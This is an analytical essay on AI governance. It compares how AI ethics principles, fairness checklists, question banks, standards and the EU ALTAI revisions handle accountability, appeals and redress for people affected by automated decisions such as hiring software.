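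Edelman called this the endogeneity of law, because the organisations a law is supposed to govern help decide what it means. According to a summary of two of Edelman's earlier articles in *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, employers at first responded in many different ways. The responses that spread were those that succeeded as symbols of an employer's effort.

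This sequence can happen without anyone wanting discrimination. A personnel manager may believe in the grievance procedure and run it conscientiously. But the arrangement also leaves managers most of their discretion, which gives employers a reason to like it, so the theory does not separate the effect of the format from the effect of employers' self-interest.

Edelman's case also complicates the idea that an organisation's own procedures have no room for redress. Employers widely adopted grievance procedures, which are a form of redress, but control passed to the employer whose decision the worker was contesting. If AI follows the same path, appeals will stay in company policies, but the company will run them. If judges then took a completed AI checklist as proof of compliance, this would be harder to reverse, because they would be giving up some of the scrutiny that only an outsider can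 provide. This is an extrapolation from employment law, not something Edelman observed in AI.

### A fairness checklist made with practitioners

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence about how people at technology companies would use a checklist. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and the fourth had been an intern there. The researchers recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. More than half were product managers, machine-learning engineers or data scientists.

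The researchers conducted 14 interviews about how teams handled fairness and what they would want from a checklist, while drafting one from existing checklists and earlier research. They then held 27 workshops in two rounds, with 38 people in all, and revised the draft after each round. Participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or hard. In the second round, participants also reacted to storyboards showing how a company might introduce the checklist.

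Participants said fairness work depended mostly on individuals who cared about it. Their companies rewarded speed, and one participant said, "I get paid to go fast." People who raised concerns risked looking like obstacles, and some worried about their careers. Another said that when a team has too much to do, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes."

That remark was about fairness, the principle that checklists supposedly handle well. It suggests that tasks are dropped when nobody has made them part of the routine, whether or not they would expose the company to outsiders. Deadline pressure also differs from fear of liability, because it leads a team to skip a harmless task as readily as a dangerous one. Participants expected particular trouble with asking diverse stakeholders for their views and with monitoring fairness after release, both of which involve people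 or places outside the team's usual work.

The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* covers six stages, from first idea to updates after launch. The word "redress" appears once, in a sub-item under stakeholder comments that reads "Consider establishing processes for redress". Third-party audits appear twice, both times as a kind of stakeholder feedback. The instruction to document why a problem could not be fixed appears 16 times. A team can always write such a note, which may help an investigator later but does not help the person harmed.

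The study cannot show that redress weakened, because the researchers set out to write a fairness checklist, not to carry over a full set of principles. They recommended that others study checklists for accountability. They were trying to avoid a box-ticking exercise and included items on whether a system should exist at all and whom it would take power from, but an appeal to someone outside the team remained a suggestion.

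### Putting an appeal on the form

Critics of this view can answer that nothing stops a form from including questions such as these:

- Who can reverse a decision made with this system?
- Does that person report to anyone on the team?
- How does an affected person reach them, and how soon must they reply?

The EU expert group's checklist contains one question about redress. Cooper and colleagues say that algorithmic impact assessments, in which developers set out the likely effects of a system, can "formalize accountability relationships". Widder and Nafus propose that customers routinely question their suppliers, for instance about whether people consented to the use of their data. They argue that merely having to answer helps a supplier acknowledge its part in the result.

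Madaio and colleagues also found a case in which a checklist gained force. One participant recalled that teams used to ship products despite accessibility problems, but that "now they definitely block shipping". One person with the list could make the issue clear without first having to win an argument.

The reply is that asking about an appeal route can show whether one exists but does not create one. A team can truthfully answer "nobody" to the first question, complete the form and release the product. Accessibility checks worked because someone could delay the release and the team could then repair the product itself. A manager could use the same power to insist on an appeal route, which would be a gain, but the applicant would still depend on the manager continuing to insist. Cooper and colleagues accept that case-by-case attention is not enough and call for lasting institutions that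 "invest others with the powers to call these parties to account".

The reply explains convincingly why a checklist cannot create an independent forum, but it does less to explain why so many checklists would not even include a question about one. If a list has room for dozens of questions about data and includes none about appeals, its writers chose that omission, and the format did not force it. They may have made that choice out of habit or because they thought only engineers would read the list.

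### The same losses from every drafter

If format explains which requirements are lost, then universities, ministries and companies should lose similar ones when they write for the same readers. Funding ties would not explain this pattern in texts by authors who have none. Madaio and colleagues found signs of the pattern in their review of checklists from a British government department, technology companies and public–private partnerships. Most consisted of yes-or-no questions, and many seemed to assume that individual practitioners could solve ethical problems by technical means. The researchers did not count items on redress, however, so their review does not show whether the checklists lost similar requirements.

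On this view, whether a document covers appeals should depend more on its readers than on its author. A ministry that leaves appeals out of a toolkit for engineers should include them when it writes for judges, regulators or the officials who buy software, because those readers can set up an appeal or demand one. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that resources meant for every kind of product can become too general to use. A checklist for one hiring tool in one country could name the office that hears complaints, so redress should be left out of specific checklists less often than out of universal ones.

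The view also predicts that the requirement to consult the people a system affects will weaken about as much as the requirement to offer an appeal, because both need outsiders to take part. This should hold even though consultation exposes a company to less legal risk.

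## The views that accountability moved elsewhere or was not the first to go

The explanations from self-interest and from format both rest on the assumption that accountability weakens. Some lawyers and standards bodies would reply that checklists and technical standards were never meant to provide remedies, because courts and regulators do that. On this view, a standard for hiring software can leave out appeals because they are outside its scope, much as a building code can leave out how to sue the builder.

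Another challenge is that accountability may not have been the first requirement to weaken. Redress may be rare in AI documents, but many of the original principles never offered it, and commitments on jobs or the environment may have fared worse.

### Remedies as a job for the law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) told its committees that requiring compliance with the law is "strictly outside the scope" of its standards. Because standards are voluntary but the law is binding, ISO assumes that anyone using a standard will obey the law anyway. A committee may ask users to know the law or to document how they meet it, but may not require them to comply.

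An edit that follows this rule can look like a weakening. In 2016, ISO's model standard, which uses rice as its subject, required that pesticide residues not exceed the limits of the country of destination. The 2017 amendment replaced this with a procedure to identify those limits. The exporter lost no duty, because the importing country's law still sets the limit, but someone comparing the two versions would record that a limit on the product had become an internal procedure.

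ISO has treated outside checks in a similar way. One draft required a "notified body", an organisation that assesses products under EU law, to approve a method of calculation. ISO advised turning this requirement into a note about the European Union, since notified bodies do not exist elsewhere. European manufacturers still need the approval, but in a country with no equivalent law, nobody outside the company has to approve the method.

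The rule justifies fewer omissions than a defender of the division might want. It stops a committee from writing "comply with discrimination law", but it allows "give rejected applicants a way to request reconsideration", which is a requirement in its own right, so a committee that leaves that out needs another reason.

Lawyers have made a similar case about existing law. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use it. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's finding that established law, including contract, negligence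 and product liability, already gives victims remedies and can largely cope without a special regime for AI. Another firm, Wiggin, quotes the taskforce as seeing "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to AI failures.

The statement supports a narrower claim than its headline suggests. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. Judges do not have to follow it, although they have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out. The same article reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. When the draft appeared, Pinsent Masons noted that the taskforce was describing existing law and took no view on reform.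 A rejected job applicant, who usually has no contract with the software vendor and no physical injury, would probably have to rely on discrimination law instead.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, offers a more guarded version of the argument. It grants that many sets of AI principles have no provision for remedy, and that those promising accountability often mean impact assessments, audit or oversight. But it also points to remedies that already exist in negligence law and in administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. People have won cases on laws that had nothing to do with AI principles:

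- In Houston, teachers challenged an algorithm that the school district used to decide whom to dismiss. In 2017 a federal court let their claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and abandoned the system.
- In Finland, a tribunal ruled in 2018 that a lender had discriminated against a man or woman it refused credit. The lender had relied on statistics about other people, sorted by criteria such as gender, first language and age, and not on the applicant's own credit history. The tribunal banned the method.
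- In the Netherlands, a court ordered the government in 2020 to stop using SyRI, a program that predicted which social security claimants were likely to commit fraud. The government had refused to reveal how the program used their data.

These cases show that people may still have a forum when an appeals clause is missing. Mobley's lawsuit also shows this, since he sued under discrimination law and needed no promise from Workday. But two of the three defendants were public bodies, and the teachers relied on the American constitutional right to due process, which does not generally bind private employers. Stopping a system may also do little for the people it has already scored, and the stop may be temporary. South Wales Police lost a case over live facial recognition in 2020, partly because they had not taken all reasonable steps to check the software for bias. They later brought the technology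 back for some uses.

Chatham House concludes that there is no clear "remedy pathway" yet. English judges reviewing an official decision typically ask whether the official considered the right factors. That test is hard to apply to a system that draws statistical inferences. Individual complaints also work better for serious harm to a few people than for harm spread over many, which a widely used program can cause.

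### Whether anyone can reach the remedy

The division of labour works only if the other institution exists and the harmed person can reach it. British policy is a useful test because ministers openly relied on existing institutions. In its March 2023 white paper, the UK government made "contestability and redress" one of five principles for AI, but said it would create no new rights or routes to redress for the time being. Regulators would instead clarify the existing routes. The government gave the example of a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job candidates, and suggested that the equality and data protection regulators could jointly advise the firm on how to let people contest the results.

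In February 2024, almost a year after deciding to rely on existing routes for contesting outcomes, the UK government was still asking regulators in follow-up guidance what those routes were and whether they were appropriate for AI.

The public consultation drew 409 written responses. According to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, most respondents who addressed redress considered the existing routes inadequate, because harm from AI can be difficult to identify and litigation is expensive. People who answer consultations are not a cross-section of the public, but legal research reached a similar conclusion. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* describes an analysis by the data rights agency AWO, which found that in areas where no specific regulator has overall charge, data protection and equality law often failed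 to give people effective redress and left them dependent on slow and costly court action. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) proposed exploring an AI ombudsman to support these people.

One can accept these findings and still defend the division. The Public Law Project's *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) called the existing legal safeguards crucial but imperfect and fragmented, and recommended strengthening them first. On that view, the courts are the right place for redress but need improvement.

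Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, break the route into four steps, which may overlap in practice. A rejected applicant would have to:

1. discover that software was involved and that it caused harm;
2. find the right body to complain to, such as a court, a regulator or the company itself;
3. collect evidence;
4. receive a decision and respond to it.

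A weakness at any step can defeat the claim. As an illustration, if half of the people harmed got past each step, one in sixteen would complete all four.

The steps also show why the division of labour cannot be complete. A court can order compensation without help from a vendor's checklist, but the applicant cannot get to court unless somebody told her that software was involved and kept a record of what it did. A technical document could require both. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights go further, as Chatham House notes, and recommend that every business set up or join a grievance mechanism. A standard can reasonably leave compensation to judges, but if it also leaves out notice and records, it makes it harder for applicants to bring a case.

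Passing a law does not guarantee a remedy either, because a duty can move from an ethics code into a statute without becoming enforceable. In 2021, for example, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved a bill on AI that set out "foundations and principles". Corrêa and colleagues, who want AI to move from ethical debate into binding law as bioethics did, feared that a bill with prohibitions and sanctions could still be a long way off.

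### Principles that may have fared worse

The other challenge is based on how well internal accountability has done. The British white paper explains accountability as an expectation that organisations will take appropriate measures to keep their AI systems working properly. It mentions clear lines of ownership, documentation and, "where appropriate", audits. This explanation leaves out Bovens's forum, but a company can assign and check the duties that remain.

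The 2024 guidance gives regulators four technical standards to consider under accountability and governance, covering the duties of governing bodies, the quality of AI systems, impact assessments, and the organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. It suggests none under contestability and redress. Pi and Proctor likewise found the standards and examples for redress "notably limited" beside those for the other principles. If accountability is treated as a single principle, it is among the principles better supplied with standards here, but a rejected applicant seeking redress would find none suggested.

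Other aims received less attention. Corrêa and colleagues list labour rights, technological unemployment, autonomous weapons and automated disinformation among the issues that AI ethics documents underrepresent. They also cite a survey of experts on the most urgent ethical problems of AI, conducted for SHERPA, an EU-commissioned study. The top five were lack of transparency, lack of privacy, discrimination, loss of human decision-making, and control and malicious use of data. The environment, employment and redress were not among them.

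For a hiring-software vendor, these neglected aims might include limiting the electricity its models use and protecting recruiters from losing work to them. A checklist that named an owner for every model but mentioned neither aim would do more for accountability than for the environment or labour, even if applicants had no way to appeal.

British ministers left environmental sustainability out of their five principles, although some respondents asked for it and human rights to be included. The ministers replied that the law already protected aspects of both and that regulators had to follow it. This division-of-labour argument, applied here to other principles, cannot fully explain which ones they chose, because they included fairness even though equality law already covered much of it.

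### Loss and original absence

A company's checklist can have dropped redress only if the principles it was based on promised redress. Some statements of principles did include it, such as Google's 2018 promise of appeal and the EU expert group's call for accessible redress. Counting only the later documents therefore can't show whether redress was dropped or never promised.

Suppose ten imaginary organisations each publish a statement of principles and then a checklist, and that no checklist adds a commitment its statement lacked.

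| Commitment | Statements with it | Checklists with it | Checklists without it | Commitments lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named internal owner | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Redress | 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Environmental goals | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Redress is the rarest commitment in the checklists, but this does not show that it was weakened most, because seven of the nine checklists without it were based on principles that did not include it either. Only the other two dropped it, while four checklists dropped environmental goals. The proportion lost was the same, at two of three for redress and four of six for environmental goals.

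The distinction between original absence and later weakening also limits the challenge that relies on it. Corrêa and colleagues' evidence that the documents underrepresent labour rights and unemployment does not show that these commitments were once strong and then weakened, since they too may have been absent from the start. The EU guidelines would provide a fairer comparison, because their seven requirements include both accountability and societal and environmental well-being.

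Critics of AI principles can also argue that accountability ordinarily implies that someone outside an organisation can call it to account, so a statement that uses the word for internal measures has already weakened the idea. The weakening would then have happened before the first document appeared. This is a fair complaint about the British definition, but comparing successive drafts cannot settle it, because it concerns how authors understood the word.

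### How far the explanations can be combined

A defender of the division of labour can agree with the format explanation about what a checklist can hold, but disagrees that anything was lost. Whether anything was depends on what courts and regulators offer. A company may also prefer to leave redress to the courts out of self-interest, because few people reach court. Its response when legislators propose a remedy is one way to judge its motive, since a company that sincerely believes remedies belong in law should not lobby against legislation that would provide them.

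The challenge to the ordering partly fits both explanations. Protecting jobs costs money, and a development team can do little about unemployment, so self-interest and format would each lead to weak labour commitments. A team can measure energy use, however, so a question about it should survive if the format explanation is right, while a company worried about cost or embarrassment might prefer to remove it.

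If technical documents leave out accountability duties because the law covers them, each missing duty should have a legal counterpart that the person owed that duty can use, such as a right to complain to a regulator. There should also be evidence that people use these laws, including complaints, decisions and corrected outcomes. Documents written for places without such laws should provide for redress more often, because the law there does not.

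The view that accountability was not the first to weaken predicts that revisions to a text with several commitments will weaken those on labour, the environment and society more than accountability, or sooner. Internal accountability should weaken least. If coders score redress separately and it still weakens more than the commitments in any of those three areas, the view is wrong about redress.

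## What counts of documents and tools show

Several research groups have counted the commitments in AI principles and in the tools meant to put them into practice. Their counts cover many organisations, so they can help show whether what happened in the EU expert group or at Google was typical.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 sets of principles and found some commitment to accountability in all but one. The specific commitments under that heading were much less common.

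| Commitment | Share of documents | Number out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Any accountability principle | 97% | 35 |
| Impact assessment | 53% | 19 |
| Evaluation or audit | 47% | 17 |
| Ability to appeal | 22% | 8 |
| Monitoring body | 17% | 6 |
| Remedy for an automated decision | 11% | 4 |

An organisation can meet the two most common specific commitments on its own. It can assess the likely effects of its system, and the row for audits also covers evaluations, which a product team can run itself. The three rarest commitments usually require someone else, such as a person who can overturn the decision or a body that oversees the organisation.

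At most 12 of the 36 documents offered an appeal or a remedy (fewer if some offered both), so at least 24 offered neither. This helps explain how AI Now could complain in 2019 that most ethics statements contained very little about accountability or enforcement, even though nearly every document in this sample had an accountability principle.

The paper by Fjeld and colleagues is dated January 2020, six months before the EU expert group published its final checklist. Many of the tools discussed below also appeared that year. Remedy was therefore already rare in AI principles before most of the work of putting them into practice began. Of the 36 documents in the paper, 32 contain no commitment to remedy, so even a checklist that covered every commitment in one of those 32 would leave remedy out.

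Most organisations never promised remedies, which is a problem for the claim that they made such promises and then withdrew them. A defender of the self-interest view can answer that drafters left remedies out for the same reasons they would later have had for deleting them. Industry members of the EU expert group did, after all, get the red lines removed before the guidelines were published. But a count of published documents does not cover earlier drafts, so it cannot support or refute that answer.

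### What each count includes under accountability

An earlier and larger survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents and found accountability less often. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they accepted only documents that came from an institution, referred to AI in the title or description, and expressed a moral preference for a defined course of action. They read texts in five European languages, coded them by hand, and identified 11 principles.

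| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Doing good | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

Jobin and colleagues count accountability under responsibility, together with liability and "acting with integrity". A document that only tells engineers to act with integrity therefore counts towards their total, although in Bovens's terms integrity is a virtue and needs no forum. The terms they list under responsibility do not include impact assessment, audit or appeal, so a document that required an impact assessment but never used the vocabulary of responsibility could count towards accountability for Fjeld and colleagues but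 not for them. This may explain part of the gap between 97 and 71 per cent, although the two teams also read different sets of documents.

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) lists "explicability/accountability" as a single item among the values that recur across guidelines. That category would include a document whose only commitment was to explain how a model works.

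The choice of category affects what a study can detect. Suppose a hiring-software vendor promises that rejected applicants can get an explanation and ask someone outside the hiring team to reconsider. Coders could reasonably put this promise under transparency, fairness or accountability. If the vendor later deleted the part about reconsidering, coders who had chosen fairness would record that fairness had weakened, while those who had chosen transparency might record no change, because the explanation was still there.

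Comparing the two surveys also gives a rough idea of how common redress is relative to other neglected commitments. In the table above, a remedy for automated decisions, at 11 per cent, would fall between dignity and solidarity, and an ability to appeal, at 22 per cent, would fall between trust and sustainability. The samples differ too much for an exact ranking, but environmental and social commitments seem to have been about as scarce as redress in the original statements, so none of them could have become much scarcer in practice.

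### Tools for use inside an organisation

In *Putting AI ethics to work*, Ayling and Chapman examined tools for applying AI principles. Between May 2019 and December 2020, they collected 169 English-language documents on AI ethics published from 2016 onwards and discarded those that offered no practical way to apply a principle. This left 39 tools, including checklists, impact assessments, guides for buying AI systems, software that measures bias, and workshop materials. They recorded who had produced each tool, who would apply it, who would use the results, and whether anyone outside the organisation took part.

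Only five of the tools had any external element. Ayling and Chapman give the total as 35 at this point, although their sample is 39, so the share is either 14 or 13 per cent. This overstates the amount of independent audit, because two of the five were public registers, which offer transparency but not an audit. The other three were standards from the engineering association IEEE, the only tools that required external verification.

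Developers, quality-assurance staff and the people delivering the product would apply most of the tools, and their managers would use the results. Ayling and Chapman were surprised at how rarely users and customers took part. Many of the tools would produce documents that a regulator or a court could use, but there was generally no requirement to publish them.

Knowing who wrote the tools helps to separate self-interest from format as explanations. Companies wrote or co-wrote about 14 of the 39 tools. Even if all of these lacked an external element, more than half of the tools without one must have come from public bodies, charities and universities. Fear of lawsuits cannot directly explain those omissions, but they are consistent with the format explanation, under which different authors writing for the same readers would leave out similar things. The evidence would be stronger if academic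 and corporate research were easier to tell apart, but Ayling and Chapman point out that scientists move between the two and technology companies fund university work.

Ayling and Chapman's comparison with older kinds of assessment gives less support to the format explanation. Environmental impact assessments, which the United States pioneered with a law of 1969–70, also use checklists, but they require public participation. The public takes part in deciding what the assessment should cover and in reviewing it, and can read the documents. An assessment that uses a checklist can therefore include outsiders when the law requires it. Of the 16 AI tools that Ayling and Chapman classed as impact assessments, all had a checklist or questionnaire and about five had a process for participation. These tools were voluntary, and at the time no law dealt specifically with AI systems. Environmental law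 is an imperfect model, though, because its practitioners have no clear definition of participation.

None of the 16 AI impact assessments included a life-cycle assessment, the standard method for measuring the materials and energy a product uses from manufacture to disposal. By this measure, the tools covered environmental commitments even less well than external checks. This supports those who doubt that accountability suffers most, but only as a comparison of what the tools contain. Ayling and Chapman did not trace each tool back to a set of principles, so they cannot show which commitments its developers started with.

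### Which principles get the tools

Ayling and Chapman sorted tools mainly by how they worked and who used them. Morley and colleagues had earlier sorted just over 100 tools, methods and research papers by the principle each served and the stage of development at which a team could apply it. They used five broad principles and placed accountability under explicability, so it had no column of its own. Counted separately, accountability makes up about a tenth of the issues that the listed items address, while privacy, fairness and explainability make up more than half. Accountability is still among the better-served topics, since its share nearly equals that of all the remaining specific issues combined.

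Many of the tools for these four topics are algorithms or software, which favours the parts of accountability that a computer can help with, such as keeping logs.

Papademas and colleagues analysed a much larger catalogue, in which the OECD had collected 938 tools by 17 July 2025 and labelled each with the objectives it served. Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability had few tools. Accountability was in neither group. The high counts for fairness and robustness fit the explanation that people build tools for what engineers can measure, since a program can test a model for bias or stability. The low counts for security and sustainability fit it less well, because engineers can also measure security and energy use. Papademas and colleagues suggest that stronger regulatory and public pressure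 may have encouraged work on fairness. They used the OECD's labels without checking them against the tools, so their figures reflect the OECD's view of each tool's purpose.

Twenty-four of the 938 were trust marks, about one in 39. A trust mark is a certificate or label for AI systems or organisations that meet stated criteria. The marks were mainly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and many were for all of an organisation's employees. Few were for policymakers or the wider public sector. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use them as "self-policing tools", though they resemble a form of external accountability. A mark with demanding criteria may still help a customer, but unless someone outside the company can enforce those criteria, it does little for an applicant rejected by an AI system.

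Most of the marks apply while a system is being tested or is already in use, and Papademas and colleagues criticise them for covering design and data collection too little. But the later stages are what matter for redress, because an applicant has nothing to contest until the software has scored them. The timing of the marks would not prevent them from requiring an appeals procedure.

Any catalogue of tools will also tend to make redress look scarcer than it is. A company can publish a program for measuring bias for others to download, but a catalogue like the OECD's wouldn't list an employment tribunal or a complaints office. Defenders of the division of labour between ethics documents and the law could therefore accept all these counts and argue that redress comes from institutions the researchers didn't count.

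### The Responsible AI Question Bank

In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built at CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation. It has more questions about accountability than about any other principle, but very few about redress. Because they assembled it from other frameworks, it also gives some idea of what those frameworks contain.

The team reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and chose five that contained questions. These came from the American standards agency NIST, the EU expert group, the Canadian government, the Australian state of New South Wales, and Microsoft. Together they had 382 questions. The team merged those on similar topics, which left 293, and sorted them under Australia's eight AI ethics principles. After trying a selection on real projects, the team revised the set again. It also added 10 questions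 based on the EU AI Act and 22 based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The final version has 245 questions.

| Principle | Questions |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 57 |
| Privacy and security | 47 |
| Reliability and safety | 42 |
| Fairness | 32 |
| Transparency and explainability | 32 |
| Human-centred values | 17 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 14 |
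| Contestability | 4 |

By this count, accountability is the best-covered principle. But 40 of its 57 questions are about managing AI, including risk, staff competence and leadership. Another 11 are about auditability, such as whether the organisation has set up mechanisms that make an audit possible. Three are about assigning roles and responsibilities, and one is about trade-offs between competing aims. The remaining two are about redress and make up less than 1 per cent of the whole question bank.

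Lee and colleagues attribute the large number of accountability questions to recent additions from the Act and the ISO standard. All 22 ISO questions went into AI management. Without them, accountability would have 35 questions and rank third, behind privacy and reliability. The ISO questions, which come from a standard about how organisations run themselves, moved accountability to the top of the table but did not give a rejected applicant anyone new to complain to.

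One of the two redress questions is whether users have an effective process for seeking redress, and the other is whether the organisation informs users or third parties about it. In hiring, the software's user is usually the employer, so a vendor with a good complaints desk for employers might answer yes to the first question even if applicants could not use the desk.

The four questions on contestability are also relevant to redress, since they cover the right to appeal and the means of challenging a decision. Including them raises the total to six, about 2.4 per cent of the question bank. The environment may be no better covered, since it shares 14 questions with social and human effects.

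Lee and colleagues found that most existing frameworks do not address contestability explicitly and tend to deal with it, if at all, under transparency or fairness. The exceptions were the Canadian and New South Wales frameworks, which governments wrote for their own use of AI, so their questions about appeals concerned decisions by their own agencies. This counts against the idea that drafters always leave out what would bind them. It fits the prediction that documents will mention appeals more often when their readers are officials who can arrange them, although two frameworks are little evidence for a general rule.

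The number of questions is at best a rough guide to how much weight a tool gives a principle. One question about whether an applicant can get a decision reversed could matter more than 40 about management. Lee and colleagues warn that their mostly yes-or-no format can encourage box-ticking, and they want organisations to support their answers with evidence.

They had a chance to add such evidence in a shorter version for investors, which has 42 questions and a set of measurements. Its lead question on accountability is whether the company has designated responsibility for AI "within the organisation". But one follow-up question is whether the company reports serious AI incidents to outsiders such as market regulators or communities, and the matching measurement is the number of incidents reported. A vendor might report none because it caused no harm, or because the people it harmed had no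 way to tell it.

The first trial of the question bank gives some reason to doubt that internal accountability has done well. In 2023 the team interviewed the leaders of eight AI projects at a national research organisation, asking three to five questions about each principle. Accountability had the most medium and high risks of any principle, mainly because the projects had not documented who was responsible for what and could not trace their work properly. Checklists may commonly include named owners and good records, but these teams had not yet put them in place.

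Contestability, by contrast, ranked among the lower risks. The interviewers asked a similar number of questions about every principle, so a shortage of questions does not explain this. A more likely reason is that these were early research projects in areas such as food security and energy, and few people had yet received a decision from their software. The result might be very different for a program that screens job applications.

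### Why the counts cannot establish an order

Evaluation or audit appears in 47 per cent of the statements that Fjeld and colleagues read, while about 13 per cent of Ayling and Chapman's tools had an external element. These figures do not show that nearly three-quarters of the audit commitments disappeared between the statements and the tools, because the first includes evaluations that organisations carry out on themselves and the second includes registers that involve no audit. Most of the tools also had different authors from the statements.

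The share of documents and tools that include a requirement can fall sharply even if no organisation weakens its commitments. Suppose human-rights groups publish 20 sets of principles, 10 of which include a right of appeal, and software vendors later publish 80 checklists, four of which include one. The share has dropped from 50 to 5 per cent because different organisations wrote the later documents, and every group and vendor may still have kept all its promises.

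Growth can have the same effect within a single document. If the Question Bank already had its two redress questions before the team added the 22 from ISO, those additions alone would have reduced redress from 2 of 35 accountability questions (nearly 6 per cent) to 2 of 57 (under 4 per cent), without anyone removing or softening a redress question.

The question bank comes closer than the surveys to allowing a proper test, because it covers eight principles and went through several versions. Lee and colleagues give the total number of questions at the main steps but break down only the final 245 by principle, so we can't tell whether the questions that disappeared were mostly about redress, privacy or something else. Even a full breakdown would need careful reading, since merging two questions about the same duty lowers the count without weakening the duty.

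To show which principle weakens first, a study would have to follow all the principles through successive versions of the same texts, and none of these reviews does that. Of the 36 documents Fjeld and colleagues reviewed, 17 promised evaluation or audit, eight promised an ability to appeal, and only four promised a remedy. Such a study would therefore have more promises to follow on audit and appeal than on remedy. Even if all four promises of a remedy later vanished, it would be hard to separate a general tendency from the peculiarities of four organisations.

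## How redress and audit fared when texts were revised

Comparing two versions of one text avoids much of the difficulty with counts, because the authors and readers stay roughly the same and anyone can see which promises were removed. The best public example is the EU expert group's checklist. The group published a pilot version in its April 2019 guidelines and the final version, called ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. Both cover the same seven requirements, so the comparison also shows how accountability changed relative to privacy, fairness and the environment.

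### Redress and audit in the EU checklist

In 2019 the group gave redress its own heading and two questions. It asked organisations whether they had set up adequate ways to provide redress after any harm or adverse impact, and whether they told users and third parties about them. To answer yes to both honestly, a hiring-software vendor would have to give rejected applicants a way to seek redress and tell them about it.

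The 2020 version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, drops the heading. One question remains, as the last item under risk management, about whether applications that can adversely affect individuals have "redress by design" mechanisms. The glossary defines these as mechanisms, such as redundancy and alternative procedures, to "detect, audit, rectify the wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system".

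The question about telling people had therefore disappeared, and the other question had become easier for a vendor to satisfy through its own internal processes. A vendor could answer yes if it ran a second model every night to re-score doubtful applications. That might help more applicants than a complaints desk would, but no applicant could start the process. The new definition is better in one respect, because it covers mistakes by software that works as intended, which are easy to dismiss as an acceptable error rate.

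The group kept the principle. It twice calls for accessible mechanisms for adequate redress in its introduction to the accountability questions. The European Commission also still includes redress in the summary of accountability on its page about the guidelines.

The audit question, unlike the one on redress, became broader. In 2019 the group asked whether outsiders could audit a system independently, but only for applications affecting fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones. In 2020 it asked this about every system. The paragraph introducing the question still contains the old limit, so the audit question covers more than its introduction does, whereas the redress question covers less.

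The group also strengthened a second audit question. The earlier wording covered external guidance or auditing processes. The later wording specifies "third-party auditing processes" and adds a follow-up about whether the third parties stay involved after development. An organisation can still answer yes to the first audit question without ever being audited, and to the second if it only has a plan.

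Some smaller changes also affect people seeking a remedy. In 2019, under technical safety, the group asked whether organisations had considered insurance against damage and whether they had taken account of liability and consumer protection rules. It dropped both questions from the final list. But it widened its question about letting third parties report risks and biases, and its examples now include "subjects", its word for the people a system affects. This was a real gain for rejected applicants, who are rarely the vendor's customers. However, the group's follow-up question is whether the organisation revises its risk management in response, not whether anyone looks at the application again.

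### Other commitments in the same revision

The environmental and social questions held up better than the redress questions, but not clearly better than the audit questions. If accountability were simply the first principle to weaken, the environmental and social questions should have held up better than the accountability questions as a whole.

| Subject | 2019 pilot list | 2020 final list |
|---|---|---|
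| Redress | Mechanisms after any harm, and notice of them | "Redress by design" where individuals could suffer harm |
| Independent audit | Possible for systems affecting fundamental rights | Possible for every system |
| Environment | Measure the impact and reduce it | Identify harms, measure the impact "where possible", and reduce it |
| Work | Risk of job loss or de-skilling | Consultation, de-skilling and training, with no mention of job loss |
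| Wider society | Effects beyond the individual user | The same, plus action against social harm and protection of democracy |

There were more environmental questions, but the words "where possible" gave organisations an excuse not to measure anything. Work now had its own heading and eight questions, counting follow-ups, but the group dropped its explicit reference to job loss, probably the effect workers fear most. Anyone who only counted questions would see a large gain for labour and miss this omission.

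The 2020 list has a similar gap between its introduction to explainability and its questions. The group writes in the introduction that the people affected by a decision must be able to understand it so that they can contest it. But the two questions are about "users", so a vendor that explained its scores only to employers could answer yes to both.

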